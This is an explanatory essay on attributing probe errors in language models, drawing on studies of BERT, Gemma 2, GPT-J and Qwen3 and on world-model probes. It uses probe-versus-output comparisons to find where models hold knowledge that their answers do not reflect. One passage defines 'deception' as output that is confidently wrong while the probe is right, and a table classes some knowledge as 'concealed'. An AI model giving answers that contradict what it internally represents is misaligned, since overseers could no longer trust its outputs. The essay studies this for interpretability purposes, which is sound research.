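Suppose a probe reports that BERT has wrongly marked a verb in an acceptable sentence, and that the error is equally likely to lie in the probe's reading or in BERT's state. Suppose also, with invented figures, that BERT rejects 80% of acceptable sentences when its state wrongly marks a verb and 10% when the state is correct. If BERT rejects the sentence, the odds are 8 to 1 that its state is wrong, a probability of about 89%. If BERT accepts the sentence, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the probe misread the state, a probability of about 82%.

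If BERT rejected 40% of acceptable sentences for unrelated reasons, a rejection would favour the state by only 2 to 1. Such chance agreement is a particular problem when the task has only two answers, because any mistake the network makes then matches the probe's wrong reading.

Two other confounds don't depend on chance. The state may be right but later layers may mishandle it, as with Yetman's upside-down map. Or the network may keep the property in more than one place, as Emu3 seems to do with spatial information. The copy the probe reads could then wrongly mark a word as a verb while BERT relies on a correct copy elsewhere. The probe would have read its copy accurately, even though BERT's answer suggests it didn't.

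| BERT's answer | Explanation it favours | What else could explain it | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | The state marks a verb | BERT rejects the sentence for another reason | Replace "waltzes" with "minuets"; another rejection points to the rest of the sentence |
| Rejects | The state marks a verb | The state marks a noun, but later layers mishandle it | Move the state further towards "noun"; no improvement fits this explanation |
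| Accepts | The probe misread the state | BERT uses another, correct copy | Probe other layers and positions, and edit the copies together |

### Two answers in the same state

A task with more possible answers gives stronger evidence, because the probe and the network are less likely to make the same error by chance. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, 800 three-digit additions such as 327 + 471, chosen so that it got half of them wrong. They probed the activation at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and the probes predicted only the first digit, where most of its errors occurred.

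One set of probes learned to predict the digit that the model would write, and another learned to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the deeper layers, the activations for different digits lay roughly on a circle, so one kind of probe read the digit as an angle:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), digit = 10θ / 2π

Here h is the activation, and w₁ and w₂ are learned vectors that project it onto a plane. This probe predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers, matching a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units. A probe that fitted the digit as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers did poorly at every layer. The probes for the true digit also passed 90% accuracy.

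The model got half the sums wrong, so a probe that merely detected the digit the model was about to write would have found the true digit only about half the time. The activation must therefore contain information about the sum that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

This arrangement allows a sharper comparison than a yes-or-no verdict does. The true first digit of 327 + 471 is 7. Suppose that the probe for the true sum outputs 8:

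- If the model also writes 8, the state probably favours 8, and the probe followed it.
- If the model writes 7, the probe probably misread the state.
- If the model writes 6, both are wrong in different ways, and the comparison settles little.

If the probe's errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong digits, it would match an unrelated model error one time in eight. Real errors are probably more concentrated than that. In 402 + 399 = 801, forgetting the carry gives a hundreds digit of 7 instead of 8, and a probe that reads an angle can easily mistake a digit for its neighbour. A shared error of one is therefore weaker evidence that the network's state is wrong than a shared error of four.

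Sun and colleagues also asked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could read the individual digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could predict the true sum accurately only at much deeper layers. A probe that did all the arithmetic itself should have predicted the sum at layer 5, so this is fairly good evidence that the probes weren't doing so, although a probe with access to every digit might still fail to learn addition from 560 training sums. The researchers conclude that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result. If they are right, some wrong readings come from both the probe and a state that didn't clearly favour one of two digits.

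Comparing the two probes also gave an error detector, which predicted a mistake when the probe for the model's digit and the probe for the true digit disagreed. Most versions were right more than 90% of the time. Detectors trained on plain sums were still right about 85% of the time on the steps of word problems.

The best detector, a single network trained directly to predict mistakes, flagged 200 steps in the word problems, of which 178 were wrong. The other 22 were the detector's errors, because it was predicting whether the model would make a mistake, and the model didn't. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 wrong ones. That rate is low if the model's state already contained the correct answer in usable form, and it fits better with the state containing only partial information.

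### Disagreements in which one side is unsure

Counting readings and answers as simply right or wrong hides how confident each side was. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, took confidence into account in an earlier study of two language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability that the model's output gave to an answer with the probability from a linear probe on the final layer, and described three kinds of disagreement:

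- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **Deception:** the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. The researchers took this word from earlier work and don't claim that the models intend to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.

In most disagreements between the probe and the network's output, at least one of the two had low confidence. Confident contradictions were rare except on CREAK, one of the three question sets, which consists of true and false factual claims. The probe also made many errors there. On the other two sets, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Someone who always trusted the probe would have attributed many of the probe's errors to the network.

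Liu and colleagues then mixed the two probabilities, choosing the weight λ on 500 validation examples:

p_mix = λ p_probe + (1 − λ) p_output

The accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent, were:

| Source of the answer | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | SciQ (science questions) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Linear probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Mixture | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

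On SciQ, the mixture beat the probe by nearly two points, so the output must have been right on some questions where the probe was wrong or undecided. Some of the probe's errors were therefore reading errors. Liu and colleagues infer that the models encode part of the relevant information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The probe also had an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because it learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL further on the same kind of questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

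GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK is also about what a model would score on an evenly balanced set by always favouring the same word. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format and thought a better one could change the pattern substantially, especially on CREAK. If the output hardly varies with the claim, it can't help explain why the probe misread a particular claim.

### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

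*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* examines an extreme case of this problem. It tested its main model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), on 600 logical arguments built from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped nouns. The model was asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO, and answered YES all 1,200 times.

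Linear probes trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the remaining one had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%, which leaves about 120 wrong readings. Comparing these with the model's answers would not show whether the probe or the state was wrong, because the model answers YES whether the conclusion is true or false. We would blame the state whenever the probe called a false conclusion valid, since the model's YES would agree with it, and blame the probe whenever it called a true conclusion invalid, since the YES would be correct.

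#### The cut-off between YES and NO

When the model can choose only between the two words, its answer depends on a single number, the gap between its raw scores for them, which the study calls the margin:

m = u · h

Here h is the final activation and u is the difference between the output weights for YES and NO. The model answers YES if the margin m is above zero. The margin ranked the conclusions well (0.887), but it was above zero for every item, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

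The study moved the cut-off by subtracting a constant from the margin, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. It fitted the constant only on structures that it didn't use for testing. Placing the cut-off at the median margin did equally well, but this requires knowing that half the conclusions are true. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also moved the average margin, to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the items largely kept their order (rank correlation 0.79).

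The corrected cut-off, at a margin of about 2.9, makes the behavioural comparison usable again. Suppose the probe classifies a false conclusion as valid, and the model answers YES with a margin of 2. The answer seems to support the probe's reading, but the margin is below the corrected cut-off, so the model's scores lean towards "invalid" compared with those for other items. The error is then more likely to be the probe's than the network's.

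#### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are uninformative, the study distinguishes three situations by comparing the probe with the margin:

| Situation | Margin | Probe | Remedy | Bearing on a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks items well | Ranks items well | Move the cut-off | Compare the reading with the margin, not the answer |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks items well | Use or edit the internal states | The output can't help to attribute the error |
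| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None of these | There may be no verdict for the probe to misread |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. The probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096) suggests that a small part of the verdict was also concealed. The lead shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version of the model and to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. "Absent" means only that no linear probe found the verdict, so a verdict encoded nonlinearly would also be classed as absent.

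Much of the probe's success on the logic task didn't depend on logic. A probe trained on states from prompts with the premises removed still scored 0.817, against 0.962 with premises. Negated conclusions were especially easy to recognise without premises (0.933), perhaps because they often sound implausible. Plausibility is thus a nuisance attribute that could make the probe call an odd but true conclusion invalid. When the false conclusion used exactly the same words as the true one in different roles, the probe scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. This gap is much better evidence that the state reflects the argument.

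The study's maze control removes plausibility as a cue. The model reads a list of an ant's moves on a grid, then a proposed final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is right. A probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500.

The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the study classifies as absent. On paths of two or three steps, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704, so the state held some information that the margin didn't reflect. The near-chance result on long paths shows that the method doesn't find a hidden verdict in every model that gives useless answers.

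#### Do the probe and the model fail on the same items?

The 4-billion-parameter model did vary its answers, and it got 82 of the 1,200 items wrong. The probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%) and wrong on the other 30. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it made about 60 errors in all. The probe was therefore wrong on 37% of the items that the model got wrong and on less than 3% of the items that the model got right.

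If the probe's errors were independent of the model's, the probe would have been wrong on only about four of the 82 items the model got wrong, rather than 30. The excess suggests that most of these joint errors have a shared cause, and an obvious candidate is a state that was wrong or uninformative about the conclusion. For the other 30 or so probe errors, where the model answered correctly, the probe is more likely at fault. But shared errors don't prove that the state misrepresented anything, since a conclusion that seems false for reasons unrelated to the argument could mislead both the model and the probe.

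The same model also used a good state badly. When the prompt asked it to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model separated true conclusions from false ones almost perfectly but swapped the letters, which moving the cut-off can't fix. A researcher who took the letters at face value would conclude that the state was wrong about nearly every argument.

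The study did not intervene on activations. Its tasks are synthetic and its largest model has 8 billion parameters, so the small gap between probe and margin may not hold for messier questions or larger models.

### Correct readings and wrong actions

A network can also represent a state correctly but use it badly when it has to combine several facts. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* by asking questions instead of training probes on activations. They gave 18 systems descriptions of situations in which a software agent had to choose its next action, such as a step in a household simulation. Most of the systems were fast models that pick from a list of options without writing out reasoning. The researchers asked separate questions to check whether each system had the facts right, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

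Across 19,663 situations, when the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had every tested fact right 73% to 85% of the time. When they had at least one fact wrong, they still chose a correct action 62% to 70% of the time. These percentages come from answers to questions, so they don't carry over directly to probe readings. But they show that inferring a misread fact from a wrong action, or a correctly read fact from a right one, can be unreliable.

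Fourteen systems also all failed on the same 141 situations despite getting every tested fact right. Chance predicted no such overlap. Different systems can therefore share errors because some inputs are hard, and a probe and a network might too. If they do, assuming independent errors, as the one-in-eight figure for digits does, would understate how often they agree without a shared state.

The researchers also give a condition for when a set of facts can support a diagnosis at all. For a group S of situations that share the same correct facts, some action must be right in all of them:

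⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, over all s in S

G(s) is the set of right actions in situation s. If no single action is right in every situation in the group, a system could have every fact right and still be unable to choose a right action from those facts.

BERT's verdict on whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't by itself show which part of speech it assigns to "waltzes". The word is a noun in both "John danced waltzes across the room", which is grammatical, and "John danced waltzes across room the", which isn't. To make the verdict informative, a researcher has to compare sentences that differ only in the word's part of speech.

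The researchers generated situations in which the tested facts did determine the action. Some models got every fact right and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to extract the facts and choose in one step. A short program that chose the action from the models' own answers about the facts was right 96% to 100% of the time. The errors came from combining the facts, and a probe that read each one correctly wouldn't have revealed them.

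A probe may also read something that hardly affects the answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Linear probes on five model variants detected these errors with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. But the same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting which errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one.

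That result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the four variants that answered without extended reasoning got only 23% to 31% of the problems right even without planted errors. Most of the cases that counted as "not turned wrong" were therefore problems that the model failed anyway. But the low accuracy strengthens the point about behavioural evidence. Planting an error lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points. If a model gets 28% of clean problems and 22% of corrupted ones right, a wrong answer is only 0.78 / 0.72, or about 1.08, times as likely when there is a planted error. If the probe reported a planted error in a clean problem, the model's final answer would barely help to decide whether the state or the probe was wrong.

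### The same question in brain research

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decode what a person is seeing from a brain scan. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes information available to the experimenter from information the rest of the brain uses. One test it describes compares the decoder's performance with the participant's, trial by trial. If a decoder for one brain area tends to fail on the trials where the participant also fails, that area is a better candidate for the source of the participant's choices. Williams and colleagues used this approach in 2007 and argued that "only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance".

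The design corresponds to checking whether a probe's errors fall on the items that the network gets wrong. It relies on correlations across many trials, so it can identify an area that probably matters to the task but not show what went wrong on any one trial.

### Measuring the probe's error on known states

Behaviour is indirect evidence about a state. When researchers know what a state should contain, they can check the probe's reading more directly. They can do this for the transformer trained on a hidden Markov model and for models whose inputs come from a simulator.

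Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, studied world models, which predict how an environment will change after a series of actions. One of them, LeWorldModel, makes its predictions as activations, not pictures, so the researchers used a probe to read positions from them. In a simulated environment called TwoRooms, they kept the target fixed and changed only the agent's starting position. They then compared two errors, each averaged over the agent's coordinates:

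| Starting position | Error in the predicted future position | Probe's error on states encoded from real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 13.2 pixels | 1.13 pixels |
| Selected | 89.0 pixels | 1.66 pixels |

For the right-hand column, the model encoded frames that the simulator had produced, so the true position behind each state was known. The prediction error rose by 75.8 pixels and the probe's error by about half a pixel. If the probe were as accurate on predicted states as on encoded ones, nearly all of the 89-pixel error would come from the world model.

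Shi and colleagues conclude only that the probe's error alone doesn't explain the failure, and they decline to assign the whole of it to the world model. The reason is easier to see in symbols. Let ẑ be a predicted state, s the true position and g the probe. One would like to write

g(ẑ) − s = [g(ẑ) − s(ẑ)] + [s(ẑ) − s]

where s(ẑ) is the position that the predicted state stands for. The first bracket would be the probe's error and the second the model's. But no frame produced ẑ, so there is no simulator record from which to read s(ẑ). The researchers can measure the sum but neither bracket. Their probe had an average error of only 1.55 pixels on held-out TwoRooms data, but those were 11 ordinary states. An unusual predicted state could lie far from anything in the probe's training data, where the probe might be much less accurate, much as probes from early layers failed on late ones.

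The search for cases adds to this worry. In the main task, where an agent pushes a block, it looked for inputs with the largest error as measured through a probe, so it would pick up the probe's errors as readily as the world model's. The probe was also less precise on that task, with an average error of 19.64 pixels for the agent's position.

Two further results make the world model the likelier source of the error in TwoRooms. The researchers matched each predicted state to its nearest visual counterpart. After the first few steps, the predictions from the selected start kept matching almost the same early state while the real agent moved on. If the predicted state hardly changes, no probe could track the agent from it. The researchers also found failures in DINO-WM, a world model whose errors they measured directly in visual features, without a position probe. In 92 of 900 configurations,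 the real path went through an opening in a wall while the predicted path stayed on the original side. This shows that such failures occur without a probe, although in a different model.

For "waltzes", the nearest equivalent would be to test the part-of-speech probe on sentences where BERT handles the word correctly, such as "The waltzes ended", and where further tests suggest that its state marks a noun. An error rate of 1% on these sentences would make a misreading by the probe less likely. But BERT's failure on "John danced waltzes across the room" may mean that its state there is unusual, whereas the 1% would come only from ordinary states. A researcher could check how far the disputed activation lies from the probe's training activations. If it lies well within their range, the 1% is a more reasonable guide.
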